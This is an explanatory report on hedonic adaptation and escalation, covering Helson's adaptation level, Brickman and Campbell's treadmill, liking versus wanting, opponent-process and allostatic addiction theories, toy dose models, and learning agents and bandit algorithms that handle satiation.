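# Hedonic adaptation and escalation: what happens when pleasure is optimized continuously

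## Why pleasure fades, and why that matters to anyone who tries to maximize it

The owner of a new sports car enjoys driving it less after some months than in the first week, although the car has not changed. Delight over a job offer and distress over a painful diagnosis also fade with time. *Hedonic Adaptation to Positive and Negative Experiences* (Lyubomirsky, 2011) includes all three examples. Psychologists use the term hedonic adaptation for this fading of the pleasure or displeasure that a constant or repeated condition causes.

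Because pleasure fades, it is hard to keep it as high as possible at every moment, whether the one trying is a person seeking their own enjoyment, a company trying to please its customers, or a program choosing what to show a user next. When a stimulus starts to please less, the obvious remedy is a stronger or new one, but the pleasure from that fades too. If this continues long enough, the pursuit may come to resemble addiction, in which the person gets less pleasure from a stronger stimulus and cannot stop. This account combines several claims that can be true or false separately, so it needs careful examination even though it sounds nearly self-evident.

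Frederick and Loewenstein, in *Hedonic Adaptation* (1999), suggest two reasons why feelings fade. The first is that fading may protect the body. Strong feelings direct attention to urgent needs, but when they persist they can do damage, as lasting stress does through ulcers and circulatory disease. The second is that fading may keep an organism sensitive to changes from its present state. Someone who walks into a dim auditorium from the afternoon sun can't notice one bulb among hundreds burning out, but can once their eyes adjust. The first reason relies on unpleasant states like fear, so it explains less about why pleasure fades. The second applies better to pleasure, because an animal still delighted by its last meal would have little reason to look for the next one.

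### The treadmill

The modern idea of hedonic adaptation goes back to a 1971 essay by the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, "Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society". They borrowed its core from Harry Helson, whose work on adaptation began with colour vision, as Edwards (2018) recounts in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*. Helson held that people judge a stimulus against the level they are used to, which he called the adaptation level. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, give the example of lifting weights. A medium-weight box feels heavy to someone who has mostly handled light objects, but light to the same person after a run of heavy lifting.

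Brickman and Campbell applied this idea to pleasure. An event pleases when it is better than what a person is used to, but it also raises that standard, so the next event has to be better still. Hot or Cool, a sustainability institute, quotes the best-known sentence on the hedonic treadmill, that adaptation condemns people "to seek new levels of stimulation merely to maintain old levels of subjective pleasure". Brickman and Campbell accepted the odd implications, writing that the happiest adult would be one with a moderately unhappy childhood, because almost everything afterwards would beat the standard. They also thought that people compare themselves with others, so a pay rise pleases less if colleagues still earn more.

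Researchers assumed that happiness adapts the way the perception of weight does. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) object in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* that psychologists and economists have extended a model of perceived brightness and heaviness to unemployment and wealth almost without restriction. People also adapt by changing their goals or rearranging their lives. Frederick and Loewenstein themselves mention a person who loses the use of their legs and takes up Scrabble instead of tennis. That person has adapted without becoming less sensitive to pleasure, and doesn't need a stronger stimulus to keep enjoying themselves.

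Frederick and Loewenstein point out that an average pizza tastes good, which is hard to explain if pleasure comes only from exceeding the usual level. A pleasure can fade from its first peak and still remain enjoyable. A maximizer who could accept that lower level would not need to escalate. The survey evidence on whether people return to a fixed level of happiness, including Brickman's later study of lottery winners, is separate from evidence on how the pleasure of a repeated stimulus changes.

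### Liking and wanting

In everyday speech, "pleasure" covers both liking and wanting. Liking is the pleasure a person feels, or the hedonic reaction an animal shows, while receiving a reward. Wanting is the motivation to seek a reward or approach cues that predict it. The two usually occur together. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, pointed out that the traditional laboratory measures (how much an animal eats, which option it picks, how hard it presses a lever) all reflect wanting. For a long time, researchers inferred liking from these measures, assuming that animals want things exactly as much as they like them.

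Testing that assumption requires a measure of liking that doesn't depend on the animal going to get anything. One such measure is taste reactivity, the movements an animal makes in response to a taste. Human babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and apes and monkeys make similar ones. In rats, sugar triggers rhythmic tongue protrusions and paw licks, while bitter quinine triggers gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs. Experimenters run a millilitre of solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube over one minute, film its face from below using a mirror, and count the movements in slow motion.

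Berridge and Robinson applied the method to rats that had lost most of their dopamine, a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists then regarded as the brain's pleasure signal. They injected 28 rats with a nerve poison that kills dopamine neurons and analysed the 12 that kept refusing all food and would have starved without tube feeding. These rats still reacted to sugar in their mouths as if they liked it, making as many positive reactions as healthy controls did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. Quinine made them gape as usual. Eight of them then took a learning test, and after three pairings of a sweet taste with an injection that causes illness, they gaped at the sweet taste, as the controls did. Seven received diazepam, a sedative that increases liking reactions in normal rats, and it had the same effect on them.

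The samples are small, though. Across the 12 rats, dopamine loss averaged 90% in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, the two dopamine-rich regions at issue. Eight rats had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, but only three had lost more than 99% in both regions. Diazepam roughly tripled positive reactions in those three, but the change was not statistically significant. Normal behavior in three rats is weak evidence by itself. *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) had already reported essentially unchanged reactions after a less complete loss, but it came from the same group. The human evidence helps more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites studies in which patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave sugar and milkshakes normal ratings even when they were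 apathetic about such rewards.

Berridge and Robinson put "liking" in quotation marks because they mean an underlying process that normally produces conscious pleasure but can occur without it. A rat's tongue movements are evidence of a hedonic reaction, but they don't establish whether the rat feels anything. The same caution applies to all the animal work.

If wanting can disappear while liking survives, perhaps wanting can also grow while liking stays flat or falls. Someone could then pursue more and more of a thing even if it hasn't become less pleasant. Researchers still argue over whether stronger wanting or fading pleasure drives escalating drug use.

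### Several kinds of change with repetition

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that recovers with rest or when something new intervenes. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes from Rankin and colleagues (2009), excludes weakening caused by tired muscles or dulled sense organs. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes a way to check for tiredness. Rats worked to switch on a light at the front of their chamber, and their effort dropped within half an hour. When the experimenters moved the light to the rear, the effort rose again, so tiredness alone could not explain the drop. The experiment measured how much the rats wanted the light, not whether they also came to like it less. Rest does not always reverse habituation quickly. Rankin and colleagues, as quoted in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*,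 list forms that last for days or weeks.

Satiety is the loss of appetite after having had enough. Sensory-specific satiety is a drop in liking for a food just eaten, relative to foods not eaten. For example, a diner who does not want more roast beef may still enjoy ice cream.

Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect after repeated exposure, so a user needs more to get the original effect. Frederick and Loewenstein describe experiments in which Siegel and colleagues gave rats slowly rising doses of heroin, until the rats survived amounts that would have killed them at the start. The rats survived when they were injected at the usual time and place, but the same dose was often fatal at an unexpected time or in a new location, so part of the tolerance was a learned response to cues. These experiments measured tolerance to heroin's lethal effect, and tolerance to a drug's pleasure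 may develop at a different rate.

Sensitization is the opposite of tolerance. With repeated exposure, the same dose or cue has a greater effect. Animals given amphetamine repeatedly, with gaps between doses, run around more on the drug than they did at first, and Robinson and Berridge report that such changes can last for months or years in vulnerable individuals.

In Helson's mechanism, the standard of comparison shifts. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a new prisoner who is so miserable in a seven-foot cell that a nine-foot cell seems hardly better. Once he gets used to the small cell, it feels neutral, and the larger one becomes worth some effort because he is now more sensitive to differences. They contrast this with desensitization, which flattens the whole response, so differences matter less too. The distinction matters to someone trying to maximize pleasure because a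 small improvement pleases again after the standard shifts, while a desensitized person gets little from a small improvement and possibly not much from a big one.

In theories of adaptation, a set point is the level of well-being to which a person is said to return after good or bad events. An opponent process is a delayed counter-reaction to a pleasure or pain that grows with repetition and outlasts its cause. Luhmann and Intelisano give the example of a young couple who enjoy a date and feel sad and full of longing when they part. In addiction theory, allostasis is a lasting downward shift of the baseline from which a person feels reward. Animal researchers look for this shift by measuring the reward threshold, the weakest brain stimulation an animal will work for. They interpret a higher threshold as a sign of a less responsive reward system.

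### Two maximizers and four links

How much this matters depends on what is being maximized. A myopic optimizer maximizes liking now and ignores the effect on later liking, while a cumulative optimizer maximizes the total of momentary liking over a long period. The myopic optimizer plays a favourite song whenever it is the most enjoyable thing available at that minute. The cumulative optimizer may leave the song alone for a week if playing it today would make several later plays less enjoyable. Both aim at liking, whereas a company that counts purchases or clicks may be maximizing wanting without having decided to.

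Escalation means a rise over time in the strength, the novelty or the frequency of stimulation, and these are different things to rise. The claim that continuous maximizing leads to escalation and then to something like addiction has four links:

1. Liking falls as the same stimulus repeats (fading).
2. A stronger or newer stimulus brings liking back (restoration).
3. The stronger stimulus deepens the adaptation, so that the next one has to be stronger again (deepening).
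4. The person goes on seeking the stimulus despite harm (persistence).

Pleasure doesn't always fade with repetition. Frederick and Loewenstein cite experiments in which people came to like initially neutral faces, or Pakistani folk music, more after repeated exposure, and they suggest that the same may be true of good wine. When pleasure does fade, restoring it depends on which mechanism caused the fading, as the prisoner and the jaded person show.

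Deepening is the link that people most often take for granted. Helson's theory implies it, since a stronger stimulus raises the standard. Research on habituation complicates this. *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* lists, as a typical feature of habituation, that the response declines faster or more markedly when the stimulus is weaker. By itself, this would make the response to a stronger stimulus last longer. More frequent stimulation does speed the decline, so a maximizer who raises the frequency may run into trouble that one who raises the strength avoids, at least for a while. And if responses to old stimuli recover while new ones are in use, even a myopic optimizer could rotate among a modest set of pleasures without ever escalating.

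Finally, persistence does not follow from the other three. A person whose pleasure keeps fading could get bored and quit, as many people do with songs and hobbies.

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Panel surveys ask the same people the same questions over years. They can show satisfaction fading after a change in circumstances, but they don't involve giving people stronger doses on a schedule. Laboratory sessions with food or music can test whether pleasure fades and whether it can be restored, but they usually end long before anyone comes to harm. Animal drug experiments come closer to showing deepening and persistence, mostly by recording lever presses.

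The measurements also differ and can contradict each other. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users pressed one of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless, yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. An observer who saw only their choices would have concluded that they felt a pleasure they denied having.

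Ratings are also ambiguous. A driver who gives the car nine out of ten in the first week and seven a few months later may enjoy it less, or may enjoy it just as much but have changed what a nine means. Klausen and colleagues note that critics raised the second possibility as an objection to Helson early on, and that he vehemently rejected it. Time spent is closer to a choice than to a rating. People may spend an hour on something because they enjoy it, because they feel drawn to it, or because nothing prompted them to leave, and nobody can tell which from the hour alone.

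## Formal models of adaptation and rising doses

A person who enjoys a daily treat less after a month might get the old pleasure back by enlarging the portion once, or might have to enlarge it again every week. The outcome depends on how the fading works, and a few simple equations show the difference.

### Three toy models

The three models below are illustrations with made-up numbers, not estimates of anyone's actual pleasure. In each, a larger dose always gives more pleasure at that moment, so a myopic optimizer with no budget and no upper limit would take the largest available dose from the start. It is more informative to ask what it takes to hold pleasure steady.

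In the most direct formal version of Helson's adaptation level, pleasure is *c* − *r*, where *c* is the dose and *r* is the standard a person is used to. After each step, *r* moves a fraction α of the way towards *c*. Suppose α is 0.2 and the standard starts at zero. A constant dose of 10 gives a pleasure of 10, then 8, then 6.4, and after 30 steps almost nothing. To keep the pleasure at 10, the dose has to stay 10 above the standard. That gap raises the standard by 2 at every step, so the dose has to rise by 2 as well, going from 10 to 70 over 30 steps. The rise per step is α times the pleasure, so someone who maintains a pleasure of 1 escalates a tenth as fast as someone who maintains 10.

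Economists have worked with models of this kind since about 1970. In *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007), the standard combines a person's own past consumption with what their peers consume. If both count equally, someone used to 6 units whose peers consume 10 has a standard of 8, and feels neutral about getting 8. The speed of adaptation varies by good. Baucells and Sarin set it at zero for what they call basic goods, such as food, sleep and friendship, so these would need no escalation. They add that for rich people food becomes a status good, to which people do adapt.

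In their equations, if a person wants to stay 10 units above the standard, and peers who stay at 10 units count for half of that standard, the person has to raise consumption only to 30, because the peers' half doesn't move. If the peers escalate too, that limit disappears. More generally, endless escalation in the subtraction model requires complete adaptation. If the standard only ever moves towards 80% of the dose, the dose that keeps pleasure at 10 levels off at 50. Adaptation to some pleasures seems to be incomplete, as with Frederick and Loewenstein's average pizza, which goes on tasting good.

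People might instead judge a dose by its ratio to the standard, so that going from 10 to 15 pleases as much as going from 100 to 150. If the ratio is held at 1.5 and α is still 0.2, the standard and the dose both rise by 10% a step. The dose grows about 17-fold in 30 steps and nearly 14,000-fold in 100, compared with 21-fold in 100 steps under the subtraction model.

*Optimal Consumption under a Habit-Formation Constraint* (Angoshtari, Bayraktar and Young, 2022) models a consumer who values consumption relative to habit, a moving average that gives recent consumption the most weight. The consumer refuses to let consumption fall below a fixed share of the habit, and the larger that share, the more addictive the habit. At 5% interest, under the paper's formula, someone who will never go below the habit needs savings worth 20 years of it to avoid eventual bankruptcy. Someone who tolerates a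 drop to half, and whose habit adjusts at a rate of 1 per year, needs less than one year's worth. The savings required therefore depend heavily on whether the standard can come down again. Angoshtari and colleagues contrast their model with harsher ones that tie the standard to the highest consumption ever reached, so that cutting back never lowers it.

Pleasure can also fade because earlier doses haven't worn off. Let *s* be the amount left from earlier doses and *c* the new dose, and let the pleasure from the new dose be √(*s* + *c*) − √*s*. Because of the square root, each further unit adds less than the one before. If someone takes one unit a day and half of the total *s* + *c* is left by the next day, pleasure is 1 on the first day, 0.52 on the second and 0.46 on the third, and eventually settles at 0.41.

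If the person now switches to about 5.8 units a day, pleasure jumps to 1.6, then drifts down towards 1 and stays there. The larger dose increases satiation, but not enough to cancel the benefit. The size of the one-off increase needed depends on how fast the leftovers clear. If only a fifth of them disappears each day, the daily dose has to rise to about 18 units.

The table gives the dose that holds pleasure at its first level, as a multiple of the first dose.

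| Steps | Subtraction (pleasure 10) | Ratio (1.5) | Satiation (halving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 7 | 17.4 | 5.8 |

With these numbers, the satiation model rises fastest at first, even though it is the only one of the three with a ceiling. Someone who saw only the first five steps would mistake it for the runaway case and think the ratio model fairly harmless.

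### Opponent processes

*An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) proposes that the nervous system counteracts pleasure, which the toy models leave out. A stimulus arouses an *a* process, which rises quickly and ends when the stimulus ends. The *a* process triggers an opposite *b* process, which builds up and fades slowly. The person feels *a* minus *b*. Pleasure therefore peaks at the start, sinks to a steady level as *b* builds up, and gives way to something unpleasant when the stimulus stops, because *a* vanishes at once and *b* lingers.

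Solomon and Corbit then assume that use strengthens the *b* process and disuse weakens it, while the *a* process stays much the same. With repetition, *b* starts sooner, grows larger and takes longer to fade.

Solomon and Corbit's best measurements come from an unpleasant stimulus, electric shocks to dogs' hind feet. During the first few shocks, the heart rate of some dogs rose by 150 beats a minute. Afterwards it often fell to 20 or 30 beats below normal and recovered within 30 to 60 seconds. After several sessions, the shocks raised it little or not at all, but when they ended it fell more than 50 beats below normal in some dogs and took two to five minutes to recover. Solomon and Corbit argue that contrast with the preceding state can't fully explain this after-reaction, because it would then have been largest in the early sessions, when that state was strongest.

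In the theory's account of opiate use, repeated doses strengthen *b*, so the usual dose no longer lifts the user above neutral and the user needs a larger one. Another dose is also the quickest way to end the withdrawal that *b* causes, so withdrawal drives the user back to the drug, which strengthens *b* again. Solomon and Corbit had to assume that the drug is the best remedy for its own after-effect, and they admitted they didn't know why. Doses can also become more frequent independently of their size. Cues that the user associates with being without the drug, such as an empty pocket, come to trigger craving early, so the user takes doses closer together until the interval levels off.

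Whether this cycle starts depends on how long *b* lasts. A laboratory dog that has eaten one M&M stares at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds and then wanders off. Its craving fades without a second sweet, so no cycle starts. Solomon and Corbit nonetheless conclude that addiction is "a possible consequence of any repeated pleasure", if stopping the pleasure leaves a lasting unpleasant state.

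That proviso matters because they had no rule for predicting which pleasures have strong opponents. They suggested that marijuana and perhaps some aesthetic pleasures have weak opponents or none. The marijuana example now looks doubtful, since *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (Koob, 2013) lists cannabinoids among the drugs whose withdrawal raises reward thresholds in animals. If researchers can choose the strength of each pleasure's opponent after seeing the data, the theory can explain escalation and its absence equally well. The theory also has no equation for how fast *b* grows with the dose, so it can't predict whether the rising doses ever level off.

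### Models of drug use

In Solomon and Corbit's theory, *b* fades and the person returns to baseline. In Koob's allostatic account, a frequent user takes the next dose before *b* has fully faded, so each cycle starts from a lower point than the last and the baseline sinks. He argues that this happens because the reward circuits adapt to the drug and respond less, and because the drug also activates separate stress circuits that work against them. In his account the *a* process also weakens with repetition, which it does not in Solomon and Corbit's. Koob hypothesizes that the low baseline persists long after detoxification, but the threshold measurements he cites show elevations lasting only up to a week.

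When *b* processes accumulate, mood can level off instead of declining indefinitely. In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) simulated a behaviour repeated so quickly that its after-effects piled up. Mood sank to a roughly steady level, then returned to its original baseline once the behaviour stopped. They wanted a way to limit how often an AI agent repeats an action, but the simulation models human mood. The baseline recovered because each simulated after-effect eventually wears off completely. A model of a lasting drop in baseline would have to include a change that persists after the doses stop.

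Two models of cocaine use explain why intake rises. In 2005, Serge Ahmed and Koob modelled rising intake in rats as compensation for a lasting decline in the function of the reward system. In 2017, Keramati and colleagues combined this idea with learning. Their simulated animal tries to keep an internal quantity near a target and finds cocaine rewarding because it quickly brings the quantity closer to that target. Chronic use slowly moves the target, so reaching it takes more cocaine. This is close to the subtraction model, except that the standard moves slowly and takes a long time to return.

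The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that someone who foresees the consequences could still become addicted. In their model, past use builds up a stock. A larger stock lowers well-being, which corresponds to tolerance, but it also raises the benefit of one more unit now, so past use can leave a person worse off and still give them more reason to use the drug.

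The toy models differ in the second effect. Suppose enjoyment is the square root of the gap between dose and standard, so that widening the gap brings diminishing returns. Going from 10 units to 11 then adds 0.15 for someone with a standard of zero, but 0.24 for someone whose standard has risen to 6. In the satiation model, the extra unit adds less after past use. Going from one unit to two adds 0.41 for a person with nothing left over from earlier doses, but 0.32 for a person with one unit left over. Past use reduces enjoyment of the original dose in both models, but it makes an increase more attractive in the first and less attractive in the second. So a fall in pleasure isn't enough to predict whether a person will want a higher dose.

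David Redish's 2004 model produces escalation without any fall in pleasure. In it, a learner updates its expectations using the prediction error, which is the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. With an ordinary reward, the expectation rises until the error disappears and learning stops. Redish assumed that addictive drugs directly trigger the dopamine signal for a positive error, whatever the user expected, so the learned value of the drug rises with every use and never levels off. If a learner corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error, and the drug always produces an error of at least 1, the estimate rises by at least 0.1 each time. In this report's terms, the model describes runaway wanting without implying anything about liking.

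The model predicts that a learning effect called blocking should fail with cocaine. In blocking, an animal that already knows that a light predicts food normally learns little about a tone that comes on with the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. If cocaine always produced a surprise signal, the animal would still learn about the tone when the reward was cocaine. Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking occurred, which counts against the model in its original form.

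### Agents that habituate and compare

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why habituating and comparing might be useful. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Their agents learned from a weighted sum of three quantities: the actual reward, the reward minus what the agent expected from that action, and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level. Setting some of the weights to zero gives a plain agent, a habituating agent or a comparing agent. The researchers tuned each type for the best performance, measured by the actual reward it collected.

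In the simplest task, an agent had 2,500 steps to find food in a walled grid of 49 squares and could stay there once it had found it. The comparing agent collected 2,097 units on average, the habituating agent 1,447 and the plain agent 1,322. The comparing agent did better because every square without food fell short of the reward it was comparing against, so the squares it visited acquired a negative value. Unvisited squares stayed at zero, which led it to keep moving to new ones. The plain agent had no preference between old and new squares until it happened to find the food.

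Habituation helped when the food moved. Over 5,000 steps, with a new location every 1,250, the plain agent collected 840 and the habituating agent 1,483. The plain agent valued the old location so highly that it stayed there long after the food had gone. An agent that both habituated and compared collected 2,846, slightly more than the 2,669 of one that only compared. Habituation made almost no difference when the food stayed put and the agent landed on a random square after each meal, with the habituating agent collecting 385 and the plain agent 383. The habituating agent's subjective reward, which Dubey and colleagues treat as momentary happiness, rose briefly on the first few visits and then stayed flat, much like the hedonic treadmill.

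The simulation closest to escalation used ten slot machines whose average payouts drifted at random. The best strategy the experimenters found was to raise the aspiration level a little at every step. An agent with rising aspirations collected about 34,600 units, against 32,200 for the plain agent and 30,900 for one with a fixed aspiration, although results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations around 10,000. Its subjective reward fell as its aspirations rose. When the ten machines were instead nearly identical and didn't drift, agents that compared payouts with an aspiration level earned no more than the plain agent and were less satisfied.

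This simulation supports the escalation claim less than it may appear to. The experimenters raised the aspiration level on a schedule, so the results show that rising standards can help an agent, but not that they arise on their own. Food in the grid was always worth 1, and no agent could increase the dose. Instead, the agents searched more for something else, which is closer to escalation in novelty than in strength. Dubey and colleagues also acknowledge that using one number for both happiness and motivation blurs the distinction between liking and wanting.

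Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He considers an agent that chooses its own goals, and proposes that it picks those with the highest expected prediction error. When the expected errors on the way to a goal are added up, with later ones discounted, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's current estimate of that value. If a goal is worth 1 and the agent's estimate is 0.3, the goal has a pull of 0.7. As the agent learns, the estimate approaches 1 and the pull drops to zero, although the goal's value hasn't changed. Someone who has solved a maze therefore has no reason to stay at the exit, whereas an agent that maximized reward would stay there for as long as the reward continued.

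In this model, adaptation follows from the agent's objective and does not require a weakened response or a falling baseline. Gershman also gives a mixed version in which the agent's objective combines value and error. If value has a weight of 0.3, a fully learned goal keeps 30% of its attraction, which resembles the incomplete adaptation that put a ceiling on the subtraction model. He leaves open how well the idea works as an algorithm and whether it predicts the goals people choose. The theory also describes what attracts an agent, so it is more about wanting than liking.

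To connect it with felt happiness, Gershman cites an experiment by Rutledge and colleagues (2014) in which recent prediction errors in a gambling task strongly predicted people's momentary well-being. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) complicates this with a task in which the size of a reward and its probability varied independently, and only the probability was worth learning about. People's happiness depended on surprises about the probability, not the amount. If that holds more widely, a program that kept surprising people with larger rewards might not make them any happier.

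### What would tell the forms apart

The most direct test would let people adjust their own dose to keep a pleasure rating constant, and record the doses. A straight-line rise would point to the subtraction model, a constant percentage rise would point to the ratio model, and a curve that flattens would point to satiation or incomplete adaptation. The test would have to run for a long time, because the first five steps in the table are so misleading. If a rating of nine comes to mean more pleasure than it did at the start, people will also raise the dose to reach it, and the curve will look like one produced by a moving standard.

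Stopping the stimulus abruptly gives clearer evidence. In the satiation model, a dose of zero gives a pleasure of zero, however much the person took before. In the subtraction model, the pleasure of a person used to a dose of 10 falls to −10, then recovers by a fifth of the remaining distance to zero at each step, at the same rate whether the habit is a week old or ten years old. In Solomon and Corbit's theory, the unpleasant period after stopping becomes more intense and takes longer to fade as the history of exposure grows, as happened with the dogs' heart rates. *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (Solomon, 1980) lists tolerance and withdrawal among the effects that often appear when a stimulus is repeated frequently. A pleasure that showed clear tolerance and no withdrawal would fit the satiation model better.

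Experimenters could also repeat the original dose after a long break. All three toy models, and Solomon and Corbit's theory, predict that pleasure returns to its original level, while the allostatic models predict that some of the loss remains. Announcing a change beforehand would separate the effects of expectation and exposure. If pleasure depends on prediction error, a larger reward that people fully expect should please them little even the first time they get it. If pleasure depends on what they are used to, the announcement should make no difference.

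Measuring how hard an animal works for a reward is a poor substitute for any of these tests. As *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out, reinforcement theory predicts that repeating a reward increases the behaviour that produces it, while habituation theory predicts that repetition decreases the response. A rat that presses a lever more often every day could be making up for a weaker pleasure, escaping withdrawal, or acting on a learned value that keeps growing while the pleasure stays the same.

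## Whether a planner maximizing total pleasure would schedule abstinence and relief

Although a break from a pleasure makes the pleasure better, a planner maximizing total pleasure would have much more reason to schedule variety than frequent abstinence.

### What a rest is worth

In the satiation model from Baucells and Sarin's *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (2007), the daily pleasure from consuming one unit a day settles at 0.41 when half of the accumulated total carries over to the next day.

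Suppose the planner can save a day's unit and take a double portion every second day. Each double portion gives 0.82, or 0.408 a day, which is slightly worse than before. The day off helps because less is left over from the previous portion, but the second half of a double portion adds less than the first, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Alternating between two different goods each day does far better. Enjoyment of each good has two days to recover and the portions stay small, so pleasure rises to 0.58 a day. A myopic optimizer would also find this schedule, because the good it didn't have yesterday is the more enjoyable one today.

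The gain from alternating two goods depends on how different they are. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues point out in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) that someone sick of one pizzeria will probably avoid another. If each portion adds half as much leftover satiation to the other good as to its own, alternating yields 0.47 a day. If the goods are interchangeable, it yields 0.41 again.

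Abstinence starts to pay once each session has a fixed cost, such as cooking or travel.

| Schedule | Pleasure per day | With a cost of 0.1 per session |
|---|---|---|
| One unit daily | 0.414 | 0.314 |
| Two units every second day | 0.408 | 0.358 |
| Three units every third day | 0.399 | 0.366 |
| Two goods on alternate days | 0.577 | 0.477 |

Any penalty above about 0.012 per session makes the double portion better than the daily one. The myopic optimizer would continue to accept the 0.1 penalty every day, since each session still leaves it 0.31 better off than staying at home.

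Scarcity alone gives the planner a reason to skip days only if portions can't be divided. Five cinema tickets give a total pleasure of 2.83 when used on consecutive days and 3.36 when used every other day. If portions can be divided, half a portion daily gives slightly more pleasure per day (0.293) than a whole portion every second day (0.289).

A threshold can also justify waiting. Someone who notices only pleasures above 0.5 gets nothing from the daily pleasure of 0.41, but notices the 0.82 that follows a day off.

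### When habits form as well

*Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) models both the satiation left over from earlier consumption and a standard that shifts with that consumption. In its examples, falling short of the standard hurts 2.25 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount pleases.

In one example, a consumer picks between goods A and B in each of ten periods. A is better but satiating and mildly habit-forming, while B is neither. A consumer who always picks the good that gives more pleasure in the current period picks A every time, for a total pleasure of 3.91. The best plan reaches 4.16. It uses B in the second period, which yields 0.29 instead of the 0.42 from A, but A then yields 0.54 in the third period instead of 0.39.

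The best plan switches between A and B until the eighth period, then stays with A. By then the consumer is used to A, and a period without it hurts. Alternating until the ninth period and then staying with A gives a total of 4.12, so a crude rule can achieve most of the gain from careful planning if the alternation stops in time. Under the same equations, choosing B in the tenth period as well would cut the total to about 3.5, which is worse than always choosing A.

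Habits also limit how much variety is worth having. With three equally good options, the planner should rotate all three if the standard moves by 1% of the gap or less per period, use only two at 5%, and stick to one at 10% or more. *Optimal consumption sequences under habit formation and satiation* (Egozcue, Dubra and Fuentes García, 2019) similarly finds that, with many goods, repeating one in every period can be optimal when habit outweighs satiation.

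A planner maximizing total pleasure may also escalate the amounts consumed. When Baucells and Sarin let the consumer choose the amounts as well, with a budget of 100 for ten periods, the best plan alternates between two goods while spending rises from 3.84 in the first period to 19.30 in the last. The planner starts low because early consumption raises the standard for every later period. The planner chooses this escalation in advance and keeps it within the budget.

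In Baucells and Sarin's model of money and happiness, spending that rose over time produced total happiness of 16.1, against 12 for constant spending, when people judged their spending mostly against their own past. When peers counted for half of the standard, the totals were closer, at 17.9 and 17.0, because the planner can't lower a standard that other people set.

If the initial standard is too high for the budget, the best plan can include a period of no consumption. The planner accepts misery during that period to lower the standard, then increases consumption from there. Angoshtari and colleagues find a milder version in their model, where consumption can't fall below a fixed share of the habit. Patient people whose savings are low relative to their habit consume only that minimum until the ratio recovers. Impatient people always consume more than the minimum, and their savings drift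 towards the lowest level that can sustain their habit. So people have a better reason to abstain when they can't afford their habits than when they only want more intense pleasure later.

### Algorithms that learn when to repeat

These plans assume that the planner knows how quickly pleasure fades and recovers. A program that recommends songs has to learn this as it goes. Its task is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which the program repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward. In the standard version, each option's average reward is fixed, so the program should find the best song and keep playing it.

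More recent versions let the reward change. *State-Separated SARSA* (2024) distinguishes "rotting" bandits, in which an option gets worse each time the program picks it and waiting doesn't help, from "recovering" ones, in which the reward depends on how long the option has rested. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) assumes that a longer rest never makes an option worse, which is plausible for a favourite song but not for everything.

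In *Recovering Bandits*, Pike-Burke and Grünewälder (2019) drop that assumption. A viewer may want a long gap before rewatching a film, but may forget the plot of a series after the same gap. Their program estimates a separate recovery curve for each option and compares sequences of several choices. If two options are about equally good now, but one would double in value after a rest, the program should choose the other first.

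In simulations of 1,000 rounds with recovery curves that only rose, their programs earned about 462. An earlier method earned 446, and a basic algorithm that learned each pairing of option and waiting time separately earned 243. All of them planned only one step ahead, so the advantage came from learning the curves faster.

In Leqi and colleagues' model, each play of a song adds to a satiation level that decays over time, and the reward is the song's base value minus a multiple of that level. They prove that when all songs have the same base value and satiation, picking the most enjoyable one at each moment is optimal and amounts to playing them in rotation. When songs differ, this strategy can be suboptimal. In their counterexample, the better song gives more reward until the last slot, when its reward has fallen to the level of the other's. Playing the weaker song one slot earlier gives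 the better one time to recover for the last slot.

Their setup also allows the option of recommending nothing, worth zero, so abstinence can increase total pleasure even without a session cost. Suppose a song is worth 1.5 on first hearing, each play adds one unit of satiation, and half of the satiation survives each day. The song's value per play settles at 0.5 if it is played daily and at 1.17, or 0.58 a day, if it is played every second day. A myopic program would play it daily, since 0.5 is better than silence. The square-root model doesn't favor abstinence in this way, because one portion every second day gives much less total pleasure than one every day. Whether silence is worth scheduling therefore depends on the exact form of satiation, and knowing that pleasure fades isn't enough to determine that form.

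Planning also takes a lot of computation. For five options and 30 steps, Leqi and colleagues needed 27 minutes to compute the best sequence. Planning up to 15 steps at a time took under two seconds and produced about as much reward. Their learning program first has to play each option many times in a row to measure how the listener tires of it, which bores the listener. Its shortfall compared with plans of the same length grows more slowly than the running time, so this early boredom matters less the longer the program runs.

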